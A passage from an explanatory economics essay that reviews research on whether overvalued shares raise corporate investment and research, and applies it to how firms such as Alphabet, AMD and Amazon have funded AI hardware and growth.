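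The result held when Polk and Sapienza allowed for share sales and when they left out every firm that had sold shares during the year, so cheap new equity is unlikely to explain it. The link was also stronger at firms whose shares traded more often and at firms that spent heavily on research, which investors find harder to value. Both patterns match the model. A company that designs AI chips could easily have both features.

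Firms that invested unusually large amounts also had low share returns afterwards, as expected if investors had overrated the projects. But Polk and Sapienza accept that such evidence can never be conclusive, because low returns might instead be a fair reward for low risk.

Gilchrist and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Polk and Sapienza's study for using Q to control for investment opportunities. A bubble raises Q too, so controlling for Q can distort the estimated effect of overvaluation. Polk and Sapienza reply that this distortion should make the effect harder to find rather than create a false one.

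Gilchrist and colleagues based their test on analysts' disagreement about a firm's future earnings. Greater disagreement should push up the share price when pessimists can't easily bet against the shares. In earlier research they cite, shares in the 20% of firms with the most disagreement returned 9.48 percentage points a year less than shares in the 20% with the least.

*Do stock price bubbles influence corporate investment?* traces what happened after disagreement rose for reasons unrelated to a firm's current opportunities. Q, share sales and investment all increased. Disagreement explained a large part of the predictable variation in share sales, a modest part in Q and a relatively small part in investment. The Federal Reserve version of the paper also compares firms on the New York Stock Exchange with those on NASDAQ, which lists many technology companies, and reports that the model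 fitted key features of the technology boom.

An exceptional bubble can have larger effects. Polk and Sapienza cite research by Robert Chirinko and Huntley Schaller, who estimated that Japan's share bubble raised business investment by about 6% to 9% between 1987 and 1989. That is a large increase for a whole economy, but much smaller than the rise in share prices.

### Could rational markets produce the same results?

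Ovtchinnikov and McConnell (2009), in *Capital Market Imperfections and the Sensitivity of Investment to Stock Prices*, repeated Baker and colleagues' main test with 91,957 observations from 1970 to 2003 and found an even stronger pattern. The coefficient rose from 0.0099 in the least dependent group to 0.0476 in the most dependent. But they argue that this pattern can arise even if investors price every share correctly.

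Part of their explanation is debt overhang, which occurs when a firm owes so much that its lenders would receive most of the benefit from a new project. Suppose a firm owes $100 million and has assets worth $80 million. Its shareholders would refuse to put $10 million into a project worth $15 million, because the firm would then have $95 million, all of which would belong to the lenders. If the project's value rose to $40 million, the firm would have $120 million and shareholders would receive $20 million for their $10 million, so they would invest.

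A firm without debt would invest in both cases. The indebted firm invests only when its prospects improve enough, and that improvement also raises its share price. Its investment therefore seems to depend more on its share price than the debt-free firm's does, even though investors have priced the shares correctly and the price doesn't cause the investment. Difficulty convincing outside investors and the potential costs of bankruptcy can have similar effects.

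Ovtchinnikov and McConnell also doubt that the index identifies firms that need to sell shares. Firms with little cash may prefer to borrow, because lenders worry less than shareholders about whether a security is overpriced. Baker and colleagues' results partly address this objection, since the firms ranked highest by the index sold more shares when their prices rose, though they also borrowed more.

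The results of the other tests are harder to explain if mistaken share prices affect investment. Investment at the highest-ranked firms also responded more strongly to growth in sales and assets and to earnings forecasts, none of which is a share price. Investment was no more sensitive to the share price at firms that seemed undervalued than at firms that seemed overvalued, although Baker and colleagues' model predicts that it should be. But that would not rule out an effect of mistaken prices, because overvalued firms could respond similarly if investors refused to fund idle cash.

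Low returns after high investment do not prove that overpriced shares caused the investment either. Ovtchinnikov and McConnell point to models in which a firm finds an unusually safe project. The firm invests more and its share price rises, but its shareholders then earn lower returns because they are taking less risk.

The evidence for catering faces a similar challenge. *Rational Stock Market Catering* (Frank and Sanati, 2016) presents a model in which managers and investors are rational and shares are never mispriced. In the model, a firm that becomes more productive invests more and pays for this partly by cutting dividends or selling shares, while investors draw on their bank savings to provide the money. When Frank and Sanati ran other researchers' tests for mispricing on data generated by the model, they got the same pattern of results as with real US data.

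A model that can reproduce the results does not prove that real share prices are correct. Frank and Sanati therefore tried three other signs of mispricing on the US data: stock market booms, an index of investor sentiment, and a measure of mispricing for individual shares. If overvaluation raises investment most at equity-dependent firms, the same pattern should appear with these measures. It did not, and the effect often went in the opposite direction. This weakens the case that mispricing caused the earlier results, though each measure has flaws.

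Frank and Sanati also describe a model by Missaka Warusawitharana and Toni Whited that does include mispricing. In their model, mispricing has fairly modest effects on investment because firms can use their cash holdings as a buffer.

### What managers may learn from the price

Managers may also respond to share prices because investors know things that managers don't. A chip company's engineers know whether its design works, but investors as a group may know more about future demand for AI computing. In support of this idea, Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang found in 2007 that investment followed share prices more closely at firms whose prices seemed to contain more of investors' private information.

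A manager who listens to investors invests better if their information is good, but managers can't fully separate information from error. Suppose the market expects 20% more output from the firm's projects than the manager does, and the manager gives the market's forecast a quarter of the weight. The manager then expects 5% more output than before, which in the earlier example raises investment from $100 million to $110 million. If the market is wrong, the extra $10 million is a mistake, even though the firm has plenty of cash, its manager cares only about long-run value and it sells no shares.

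Morck and colleagues think managers are less likely to make this mistake with their own firm's share price, because they usually know more about the firm than investors do. Managers are more likely to make it with share prices across an industry or the whole market, where investors may know more than they do. A company could therefore start a custom chip programme partly because other AI companies' shares are expensive, even if its own are not.

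## Does expensive equity pay for useful research or for waste?

Most of the studies so far measured capital expenditure. Designing a chip is closer to research, because nobody knows in advance whether the design will work and a failed one leaves little to sell. Research spending also seems to respond more strongly than capital expenditure to overvalued shares, so it matters whether the extra research is useful.

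### Why young firms pay for research with shares

A lender receives only the agreed interest if a project succeeds, but can lose the whole loan if it fails. Suppose a bank wants to earn 5% on average from one-year loans of $100 million to projects with a 20% chance of failure. If the bank recovers nothing from failed projects, each successful borrower must repay $131 million, because 80% of 131 is about 105. If each loan instead pays for a data centre that the bank could sell for $70 million after a failure, a repayment of $114 million is enough.

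Few research projects earn enough to cover a 31% interest rate. Such a rate also encourages borrowers to take bigger risks, since the bank bears most of the loss, so lenders often refuse to lend. Shareholders can accept the same odds because they share in the profits if a project succeeds. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that better-developed credit markets have a modest effect on investment in fixed capital and none on research. They also found that access to share finance is particularly important for risky, intangible investments.

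According to Hall and Lerner's *Financing R&D and Innovation* (2009), large established firms prefer to pay for research with their own money and manage their cash flow so that they can. A young firm without profits has to raise the money from outside.

The American research boom of the 1990s fits this pattern. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that cash flow and share sales had significant effects on research at young high-technology firms, but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom. That supply included the firms' own cash flow, so the result does not show that high share prices alone explain most of it.

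Young firms mattered to the whole economy because they did so much of the research. *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) reports that by 2000, firms that had recently joined the stock market performed more than half of all research in five key high-technology industries and had close to half of the sales. Some of them rapidly displaced the industry leaders.

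*Misvaluation and Corporate Inventiveness* (Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2020) reports yearly averages for listed US firms during the boom and after it ended. Research spending rose from 6.9% of assets in 1992 to 11.3% in 2000, fell to 9.2% in 2001, and recovered to 10.4% by 2003. Capital expenditure fell from 7.7% of assets in 2000 to 4.9% in 2002 and stayed there in 2003, so the crash did more lasting damage to spending on equipment than to research.

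### Overvaluation and patents

Ideally, researchers would move share prices up or down at random and observe how firms responded. Dong and colleagues tried to approximate this using withdrawals from mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Large withdrawals force a fund to sell shares, which temporarily lowers their prices even if nothing has changed at the firms. A firm not hit by such selling is likely to have a higher share price, relative to its prospects, than one that is.

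Fund managers might choose to sell the firms with the worst prospects, so Dong and colleagues calculated what each fund would have sold if it had cut all its holdings by the same proportion. They excluded funds that specialise in one industry. Shares in the 10% of firms with the heaviest calculated selling underperformed the market by about 12%.

The sample had 63,488 yearly observations of US firms from 1981 to 2012, with patent data up to 2008. The table shows how much research and patents increased when overvaluation rose by one standard deviation. All increases are relative to the average for the whole sample.

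| | All firms | Fifth of firms with the most heavily traded shares |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 16.8% | 29.8% |
| Number of patents | 9.0% | 39.2% |
| Total citations by later patents | 4.4% | 15.1% |
| Novelty (citations per patent) | 9.8% | 27.4% |
| Originality (range of technologies that a patent draws on) | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Scope (range of technologies in which later patents cite it) | 9.6% | 28.1% |

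For a firm that spends $3 billion a year on research, an extra 16.8% is about $500 million, roughly the cost of designing an advanced AI chip. Overvaluation also predicted research spending almost as well three years later, and it predicted most of the patent measures slightly better.

Overvalued firms did more research and their patents were more ambitious, but it is less clear that they got good value for their money. Across all firms, patents increased by a smaller percentage than spending, so an extra dollar bought fewer patents than an average one. Among firms with heavily traded shares, however, patents increased by a larger percentage than spending.

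In an earlier version of the study, *Stock Market Overvaluation, Moon Shots, and Corporate Innovation*, Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2017) compared how strongly research spending and capital expenditure respond to overvaluation. Research spending responded 4.4 times as strongly as capital expenditure when they measured overvaluation by fund withdrawals, and 8.3 times as strongly when they compared each share price with a value based on analysts' earnings forecasts. They suggest that investors find research harder to value than ordinary equipment and so make larger mistakes about it, which gives managers more opportunity to sell overpriced shares or cater to investors' enthusiasm.

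Overvaluation increased research mainly through channels other than share sales. Dong and colleagues estimated how much overvaluation increased share sales and borrowing, and how much research rose with each. Share sales accounted for 27% of the total effect and borrowing for less than 1%. The remaining 72% could include catering to investors, managers who share investors' optimism, and boards that give the managers of a highly valued firm more freedom. Enthusiastic customers, suppliers and recruits may also make research more profitable. The estimate may understate the role of share sales, because it uses each year's sales and could miss money raised in one year and spent in the next.

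The effects were generally stronger at firms that could raise money most easily. A rich company's share price could therefore influence its chip research even if the company never sells a share. By contrast, Baker and colleagues found that capital expenditure followed share prices most closely at firms short of cash. Dong and colleagues suggest Tesla and SpaceX as possible examples of investors' enthusiasm promoting ambitious projects, but they did not test either case.

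Patents are also an incomplete measure of success. The UCLA Anderson Review notes in its summary of the research that more innovative patents don't guarantee profits for the firm or its shareholders. Dong and colleagues do not judge whether the benefits of the extra innovation exceed its cost.

### Start-ups that raised money in a boom

Start-ups give a more direct test of what the money achieved, because they eventually fail, are bought or go public. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tracked the outcomes, up to the end of 2010, of 12,285 US start-ups that first raised money from venture capital funds between 1985 and 2004. These funds specialise in young, risky firms and make most of their profits from a few large successes.

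The table compares start-ups that first raised money in busy quarters, when funds backed an unusually large number of new firms, with those that did so in quiet quarters. The last three rows cover only the firms that later went public.

| | Quiet quarters | Busy quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 18% | 32% |
| Sold shares to the public | 13% | 10% |
| Average value just before the sale | $200 million | $376 million |
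| Patents from the first three years | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 5.5 | 8.4 |

Investments made in busy quarters failed more often but also had larger successes, which suggests that investors chose riskier firms. If they had simply become careless, their successes should have been worse too. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in the busy market of 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated internet search. The stake was worth $4 billion when Sequoia sold it in 2005.

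The larger successes from busy quarters may not have made up for the lower chance of success. Part of the difference in value came from when the firms went public. After allowing for this and other differences, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that a successful firm from a fairly busy quarter was worth $54 million more than one from a fairly quiet quarter, or about 17% of the average. But its chance of going public was almost a quarter lower. Multiplying the two suggests that the expected value from going public was about 10% lower for a start-up from a busy quarter. This rough calculation leaves out firms that were acquired instead.

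Both experienced and inexperienced investors had more failures among the firms they funded in busy quarters, but only the experienced investors had clearly larger successes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that experienced investors may have been the only ones to make money from the more novel firms.

Busy quarters might simply be the times when risky new technologies appear. To separate the effect of money from the effect of better ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established, profitable companies, often in older industries. But pension funds and universities tend to decide together how much to put into buyout and venture capital funds, so money can flow into venture capital for reasons unrelated to new technology.

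When they used only this part of the variation in funding, the pattern became stronger. Start-ups failed more often, and the successful ones were worth more and had more patents. Abundant money therefore seems to change which projects investors choose, perhaps because they worry less about whether the next round of funding will be available. The test would be misleading if something else, such as low interest rates, both attracted money to buyout funds and made investors more willing to take risks two years later.

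In their review *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf likewise emphasise that booms can change which firms get money, and on what terms, regardless of the opportunities available. A boom may determine whether anyone tries a risky chip design.

### What investors paid for new ideas

Buyers may overpay for a start-up's shares in a boom, so a high value when it goes public doesn't prove that the start-up was useful. *How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) compared share prices with companies' later results. According to the Carlson School, where Loualiche teaches, the study used more than a million patents issued between 1962 and 2017 in 49 industries, and followed their owners' sales, profits and productivity for up to five years.

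New patents had real value, but during a bubble they raised their owners' share prices by 40% more than the later results justified. If those results justified a $100 million rise in market value, the actual rise would have been about $140 million.

During bubbles, competitors' share prices moved little when a rival announced an invention, even though their profits suffered. Haddad and colleagues explain this with a theory in which investors disagree about which firms will succeed. A shareholder who is sure that their own firm will win has little reason to sell when a rival announces an invention. But the firms cannot all win, so the market's valuations of their inventions add up to too much.

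The same mistake could happen with custom AI chips. If a chip helps its owner take customers from a competitor, the owner's gain is partly the competitor's loss. A rise in the owner's share price would then overstate the benefit to the industry, even if it correctly reflected the benefit to the owner.

### When managers try to justify the price

The patent studies give some reason to think that overvaluation pays for useful work. The Harvard economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) that it can instead destroy a healthy business. He meant shares that trade at two or more times their real value, not small pricing errors.

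By definition, the managers of an overvalued firm cannot produce the results that its share price requires, except by luck. At first they enjoy the attention and easy access to money. Once they have used up their good projects, they start buying other companies or funding bad projects that investors like, to keep up the appearance of growth. Some eventually manipulate the accounts.

Stein's sensible manager would sell overpriced shares and put the money in Treasury bills. Jensen doubts that a board would tolerate a manager who admitted the shares were too expensive. He imagines the board replying, "If you can't do it, we will get someone who can." Paying executives in shares makes the problem worse, because they lose money when the price falls.

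Much of his evidence comes from takeovers at the end of the 1990s. He cites research by Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz, who measured how buyers' share prices changed in the three days around each announcement. Buyers lost $240 billion between 1998 and 2001, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. Even after counting gains at the acquired companies, shareholders lost $134 billion between 1998 and 2001.

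Some of that loss was a correction of earlier overvaluation rather than waste. In the 87 worst deals, the buyers' shareholders lost $2.31 for every dollar spent, which is more than they would have lost if the purchases had been worthless. Moeller and colleagues conclude that these announcements also made investors reconsider what the buyers themselves were worth.

Pressure to justify a share price can also reduce research. Jensen cites a survey of 401 finance chiefs, 80% of whom said their companies might cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a quarterly earnings target. More than 55% said they would delay a project even if this sacrificed a little value. Spending on a chip design reduces reported profit immediately, so managers may cancel the design if their investors care about this quarter's earnings, or expand it, even if it is a bad project, if their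 investors care about a story of future growth.

Jensen's examples are mostly famous failures such as Enron. They show how overvaluation can damage a firm, but not how often it does. Dong and colleagues included ordinary listed firms in their study, but their measure captures much smaller price errors than Jensen had in mind.

### Nortel and the fibre boom

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, is one of Jensen's most detailed cases. Between 1997 and 2001 its chief executive, John Roth, bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion, often paying with Nortel's rapidly rising shares. Nortel's share price fell by more than 90% from its peak in September 2000. The company wrote off most of the acquisitions and closed most of their operations.

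Paying with overvalued shares can benefit the buyer's existing shareholders. Suppose a firm buys a business worth $800 million with shares priced at $1 billion but worth only $500 million. Its existing shareholders gain about $300 million, even if the share price later collapses. If the firm then closes the business, they lose $500 million instead. Nortel's shareholders might have benefited from the boom if the company had bought businesses it could keep running.

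Jensen estimates that the strategy cost shareholders $44.5 billion. Nortel was worth $24 billion at the end of 2001, but would have needed to be worth $68.5 billion to give its October 1997 shareholders a return of 12% a year. At the 1997 share price, the company would have been worth about $42 billion, so about $18 billion of the loss was a fall in value and about $26 billion was the return that shareholders had missed.

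Even this probably overstates what the shareholders of 1997 lost through bad decisions. The calculation covers all of Nortel's shares, including those it issued later to pay for acquisitions. It also counts the whole loss as a result of the company's strategy, although demand for telecommunications equipment collapsed across the industry. But the share price finished 44% below its 1997 level, so the fall erased more than the temporary overvaluation.

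The boom also left physical assets. Telecommunications companies spent many billions of dollars laying fibre-optic cable around the world, and Jensen reported in 2005 that more than 90% of it had never carried traffic. Unused cable can become useful if demand grows, but Nortel's closed businesses left much less behind, and people who worked in them lost their jobs. Nortel had 94,500 employees at its peak and expected to have 45,000 by the end of 2002.

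An AI boom could leave both lasting and short-lived assets. Buildings and power connections can remain useful until demand grows, as cable did. A chip loses value much faster as better ones appear, and an unfinished design may be worth nothing unless its engineers apply what they learned to other projects.

### Who gains and who pays?

A project can lose money for the firm and still benefit society. Suppose a large firm sells new shares worth $700 million for $1 billion and spends it all on research. In the useful case, the research is worth $800 million to the firm, including $200 million taken from rivals' profits. Customers and other firms gain $600 million. In the wasted case, the research produces nothing. The table shows each group's gain or loss in millions of dollars, ignoring the new shareholders' small portion of the project's result.

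| | Useful research | Wasted research |
|---|---|---|
| New shareholders | −300 | −300 |
| Existing shareholders | +100 | −700 |
| Rivals | −200 | 0 |
| Customers and other firms | +600 | 0 |
| Society as a whole | +200 | −1,000 |

A firm with fairly priced shares would reject the useful project, because it costs $1 billion and brings in only $800 million. Here the shares are overpriced, so new shareholders unknowingly pay for the project, and society is better off. Keynes made a similar argument about the boom of the late 1920s. He wrote in 1931 that some of the investment was foolish, but that the world was "enormously enriched" by what people had built.

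The result depends on the $600 million that goes to customers and other firms, and none of these studies measured that amount. Citations show that other inventors built on overvalued firms' patents, but not how much money anyone made. A custom AI chip that a company uses only in its own data centres may benefit outsiders less than a product that anyone can buy. The company's customers gain if it passes on the savings through lower prices or better services, and other firms gain if they learn from the chip's design.

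Most investors who lose money in a crash bought their shares from other investors, so their money never paid for research. A firm's market value can therefore rise and fall by hundreds of billions of dollars while the firm raises very little.

Jensen objects to benefiting existing shareholders at the expense of new ones. A firm that sells shares must disclose how it will use the money, and he doubts that it could do this honestly while exploiting the buyers. The buyers also become owners, who can put pressure on managers once they discover they were exploited. He thinks managers create the most value in the long run by treating present and future shareholders equally.

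## By which routes does a high valuation pay for AI hardware?

A high share price brings a firm no money by itself. The firm has to sell new shares, pay people in shares instead of cash, or persuade lenders that its valuation makes its debts safe. It can also spend its own money on projects that less patient shareholders would stop. The cost falls in a different place with each route.

### Selling new shares

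Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold shares in June 2026 in what was set to be the largest equity offering ever, according to Bloomberg data cited in PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand*. On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) announced that it would raise $80 billion to expand its AI computing. The next day it raised the total to $84.75 billion. The banks running the sale then used their options to buy more shares, which brought the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings*. The table shows the parts of the offering in billions of dollars.

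| | Announced | Priced | With the banks' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shares sold to the public | 15 | 18 | 20.7 |
| Convertible preferred shares sold to the public | 15 | 16.75 | 19.3 |
| Common shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradual sales on the stock market | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 84.75 | 90 |

The public paid $355.20 for each Class A share, which carries a vote, and $351.80 for each Class C share, which does not. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, paid about 1% less, at $351.81 and $348.20. Fees and expenses took about 1% of what the public paid for common shares, far below the 10% cost of selling shares that Hommel and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

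Owners of the preferred shares receive a dividend of 6.25% a year. In May 2029 the preferred shares convert into common shares, and the number of common shares each owner gets depends on the common share price at that time. The table shows what an investor who paid $1,000 for preferred shares that convert into Class A would receive.

| Class A price in May 2029 | Class A shares received | Their value |
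|---|---|---|
| $284 | 2.816 | $800 |
| $355 | 2.816 | $1,000 |
| $400 | 2.500 | $1,000 |
| $444 | 2.252 | $1,000 |
| $533 | 2.252 | $1,200 |

These investors bear the whole loss if the share price falls, but miss the first 25% of any rise. In effect, Alphabet may end up selling its shares at $444 instead of $355. It pays for that chance with dividends of about $1.2 billion a year. By the time of conversion, these add up to roughly 18% of the money raised. Alphabet also paid banks $1.0 billion for options that will give it some shares back if the price has risen a lot by then.

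Alphabet had 12,116 million shares at the end of March, according to its quarterly report for the period to June. It sold about 87 million common shares in June, which left the earlier shareholders with 99.3% of the firm. The preferred shares will add between 44 and 54 million in 2029. If Alphabet made all $40 billion of its gradual sales at $350 a share, it would add another 114 million. Raising the full $90 billion would then reduce the earlier shareholders' stake to about 98%. At half the share price, their stake would have fallen to about 96%, so the high price let them keep roughly two percentage points more of the firm, though it saved them money only if the shares were overpriced.

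The sale does not appear to have alarmed investors. They asked for more shares than were on offer, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). Parameter reported that about a week later, Class A shares traded at $364.26 and the preferred shares, sold at $50 each, traded at about $50.70. The Class A price was 2.6% above the offer price, though that comparison leaves out any fall between the announcement and the pricing.

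On 29 October, the day after Alphabet's third-quarter results, Class A shares fell 12.64% to $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). That is $71, or 20%, below the June offer price. The fall alone doesn't show whether the June price was too high, because investors learned a good deal in between. If the October price had been the right one all along, then by Stein's formula existing shareholders would have gained about $6 billion from the new investors who bought common shares in June. This is about 50 cents for each share they already owned, compared with the $71 that each had lost. Even a well-timed sale does little for existing shareholders when the firm sells less than 1% of itself.

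In the gradual sales, known as an at-the-market programme, banks sell new shares on the stock exchange in small amounts at that day's price. Alphabet had sold none this way by 30 June. In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of new shares, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). All of this probably came from the programme, since the other sales had closed in June. Alphabet had then raised about $62 billion of the $90 billion across all the sales.

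Selling shares gradually leaves the firm exposed to changes in its share price. If Alphabet still had $27.6 billion to raise, it would need to sell 79 million shares at $350 but 97 million at $284. The June sales carried no such risk because Alphabet already had the cash. Avoiding this risk is the main attraction of selling early to fund a slow hardware programme, as in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of financing risk.

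### Paying staff in shares

Technology firms pay many employees partly in shares, which they promise and then hand over in instalments while the employee stays. This suits a chip programme because much of its early cost is salaries, which lenders are reluctant to finance.

Suppose a chip team costs $200 million a year and the firm pays half of that in shares, saving $100 million in cash each year. A firm worth $5 billion would give up about 2% of its equity a year, or close to 8% over a four-year programme, while a firm worth $3.5 trillion would give up about 0.003% a year.

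The cost is real in both cases, because the firm could have sold the same shares to investors for $100 million and paid the staff in cash, leaving existing shareholders with the same smaller portion of the firm. Accountants therefore deduct the value of the shares from profit, but they add it back when they calculate cash flow from operations because no cash leaves the firm. Alphabet's share-based pay was $14.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or 17% of its operating cash flow. An analyst who treats all of that cash flow as earnings for shareholders ignores this cost.

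Even the $14.7 billion is probably too low. Firms usually record share-based pay at the share price on the day they promise the shares, and Alphabet's price had risen steeply since it made many of its promises. Alphabet paid $10.8 billion in taxes for employees when they received their shares. If tax took 40% of the shares' value, employees received shares worth about $27 billion, nearly twice the recorded expense. A rising share price lets a firm promise fewer shares for the same amount of pay, but it also increases the cost to shareholders of shares already promised.

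Staff can also end up subsidising the firm. If they accept shares at a price that is 25% too high, each $100 of pay is worth $80. If they sell the shares as soon as they receive them, they avoid most of that loss and the investors who buy them bear it instead. After a sharp fall in the share price, the firm may have to promise many more shares to stop its engineers from leaving.

These payments explain why much of Alphabet's offering will not buy hardware directly. The company expected to use about $30 billion from the gradual sales to pay taxes on shares that employees receive in 2026. When an employee is due 100 shares at $350, the $35,000 counts as income. At a tax rate of 40%, Alphabet withholds 40 shares, gives the employee 60 and pays the tax authorities $14,000 in cash. Under the new arrangement, which began in 2026, it also sells about 40 new shares to investors to recover the $14,000.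 The employee still receives 60 shares, but the number of Alphabet shares in issue rises by about 100 instead of 60.

Of the $90 billion, $30 billion was for these taxes, and another $10 billion of the gradual sales had no specific purpose. The June sales brought in $48.5 billion after fees and the cost of the options. That is about a quarter of Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026, which EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) puts at $195 billion to $205 billion. Alphabet reserved even this money for "general corporate purposes", including AI infrastructure, and did not promise to spend it on hardware.

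Earmarking matters little, since a dollar that investors provide for taxes frees a dollar of Alphabet's own money for chips. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $55.7 billion on acquisitions, intangible assets and stakes in mostly unlisted companies. That was more than it had raised from selling its own shares, so one could as easily say that the new shareholders paid for those purchases rather than for chips.

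Alphabet also stopped buying back its shares. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. This saved almost as much cash as the $30.5 billion it raised from common shares in June, and the saving did not depend on the share price.

### Paying customers and acquired firms in shares

A firm can also use its shares to win an order. In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, agreed to supply OpenAI with enough chips to draw 6 gigawatts of power. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

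OpenAI gets the shares in stages. According to AMD's filing on the deal, the first stage depends on the first gigawatt of chips, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026, and the last depends on the full six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach rising targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones.

AMD's shares closed at about $165 on the last trading day before the announcement. At that price, 160 million shares were worth $26 billion, though the conditions made the warrants worth less. At $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. Each $10 change in AMD's share price changes the value of the full package by $1.6 billion.

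The warrants are in effect a discount on the chips, and US accounting rules require AMD to deduct their cost from its revenue. AMD's existing shareholders pay through dilution, since their combined stake would fall to about 91% if OpenAI received every share. They seemed to think the order was worth it, as AMD's share price rose by almost a quarter on the day, adding about $63 billion to its valuation. That gain was more than twice what the shares promised to OpenAI had been worth the day before.

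The price targets partly protect AMD's existing shareholders. OpenAI gets the last shares only if AMD's share price reaches $600. Existing shareholders would by then have seen the price more than triple since the deal, and the $96 billion would come out of their gain.

The same targets make the warrants an unreliable source of money for OpenAI. It can sell the shares, or borrow against them, to pay for chips. But it gets the most when AI shares are expensive and investors are probably eager to fund it anyway. If AI shares crash, the later warrants may never pay out, at the same time as other investors become harder to find. The arrangement therefore adds to OpenAI's financing risk. It also pays for AMD's chips rather than the design of a custom one, so it competes with OpenAI's own Jalapeño programme.

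A company can also use its shares to buy whole companies, as SpaceX did when it bought xAI. If the shares are overpriced, the sellers of the acquired firm bear part of the cost, as in Nortel's purchases. But sellers who understand this will ask for more shares, so the buyer gains only to the extent that the sellers are as optimistic about its shares as other investors are.

### Borrowing on the strength of the shares

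Lenders have a claim on a firm before its shareholders do. If a firm with $20 billion of debt has shares worth $100 billion, investors value the whole business at $120 billion. The business could lose five-sixths of its value before it was worth less than its debt. A high valuation also lets the firm repay the debt by selling new shares.

Alphabet has a large cushion of this kind. It had just over $100 billion of debt in early June and issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, so its debt was probably about $130 billion by the end of September. After falling on 29 October, its shares were worth about $3.5 trillion, or 27 times its debt. A further fall of 90% would leave them worth more than twice the debt.

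But this cushion shrinks when the share price falls, which tends to be when a lender needs it. Suppose the firm with $20 billion of debt pays 8% interest and has no cash coming in from its business. It owes $1.6 billion a year in interest, which it can raise by selling new shares equal to 1.6% of its valuation. If investors lose faith and the shares fall by 90%, the firm must sell new shares equal to 16% of its valuation every year to pay the same interest, and when the debt falls due, it will owe twice what all its shares are worth.

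Cash flow protects lenders better than a high valuation does because it does not depend on opinions about the future. Alphabet's operations brought in $174 billion in the year to March 2026. If it pays 5% on $130 billion of debt, its interest is $6.5 billion a year, which it could pay many times over whatever happened to its share price. Lenders to Alphabet can therefore mostly ignore its valuation, but those lending to a loss-making chip company have to consider it and will usually want a high interest rate, equipment as security, or the right to convert the loan into shares.

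The different ways of raising money also support each other. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in June that the company wanted to combine cash flow, debt and new equity while keeping one of the strongest balance sheets in the world. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet raised about $85 billion by borrowing and about $62 billion by selling shares. New equity makes further debt safer, which may be one reason the cash-short firms in Baker and colleagues' study raised debt and equity together.

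A trusted firm can also support AI hardware by guaranteeing other firms' payments. By the end of September, Alphabet had guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of payments on data centres and power equipment that belong to other firms, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). If a data centre's tenant fails to pay, Alphabet pays instead. This lets the owner borrow more cheaply, and computing capacity gets built without Alphabet spending anything at the start. Alphabet's shareholders bear the risk that it will have to pay, which is most likely if demand for AI collapses, when their shares would also be falling.

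### Shareholders who tolerate losses

Shareholders' patience can matter even at a firm that raises no money. Suppose designing a chip reduces a firm's profit by $500 million this year. If investors value the firm at 20 times its profit and treat the lower figure as permanent, its valuation falls by $10 billion. If they see the spending as temporary, the valuation falls by at most $500 million, and it rises if they expect the chip to save more than it costs. Managers who fear dismissal or a takeover can approve the design much more easily when investors see the spending as temporary.

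People who believe in this route usually cite Amazon. Jeff Bezos told shareholders in his 1997 letter that he would choose long-term cash flow over accounts that looked good. Amazon then lost money every year until 2003, and by then its losses totalled about $3 billion. Yet investors valued it at tens of billions of dollars at the height of the technology boom.

Amazon's accounts show that it relied mostly on debt, which looks less like patience from investors. It raised only about $50 million when it first sold shares to the public in 1997. Most of the later money came from bonds, including convertible bonds worth $1.25 billion in early 1999 and €690 million in February 2000. Amazon's high share price helped it sell these bonds because buyers hoped to profit by converting them into shares.

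Amazon's losses also used much less cash than their size suggests. It reported losses of $2.7 billion between 1999 and 2001, but its operations used only about $340 million of cash, and it spent another $470 million on equipment and software. Much of the remaining loss came from writing down acquisitions and stakes in other internet companies, some of which it had bought with its own shares. Customers also paid Amazon at once, while it paid its suppliers weeks later, so growth brought in cash. A custom chip programme for a firm's own data centres has no customers whose payments arrive before its suppliers' bills are due.

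Shareholders did not remain patient either, and Amazon's share price fell by more than 90% between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001. The company survived partly because it had sold its euro bonds weeks before the market began to fall, and the bondholders could not demand their money back just because the shares had fallen.

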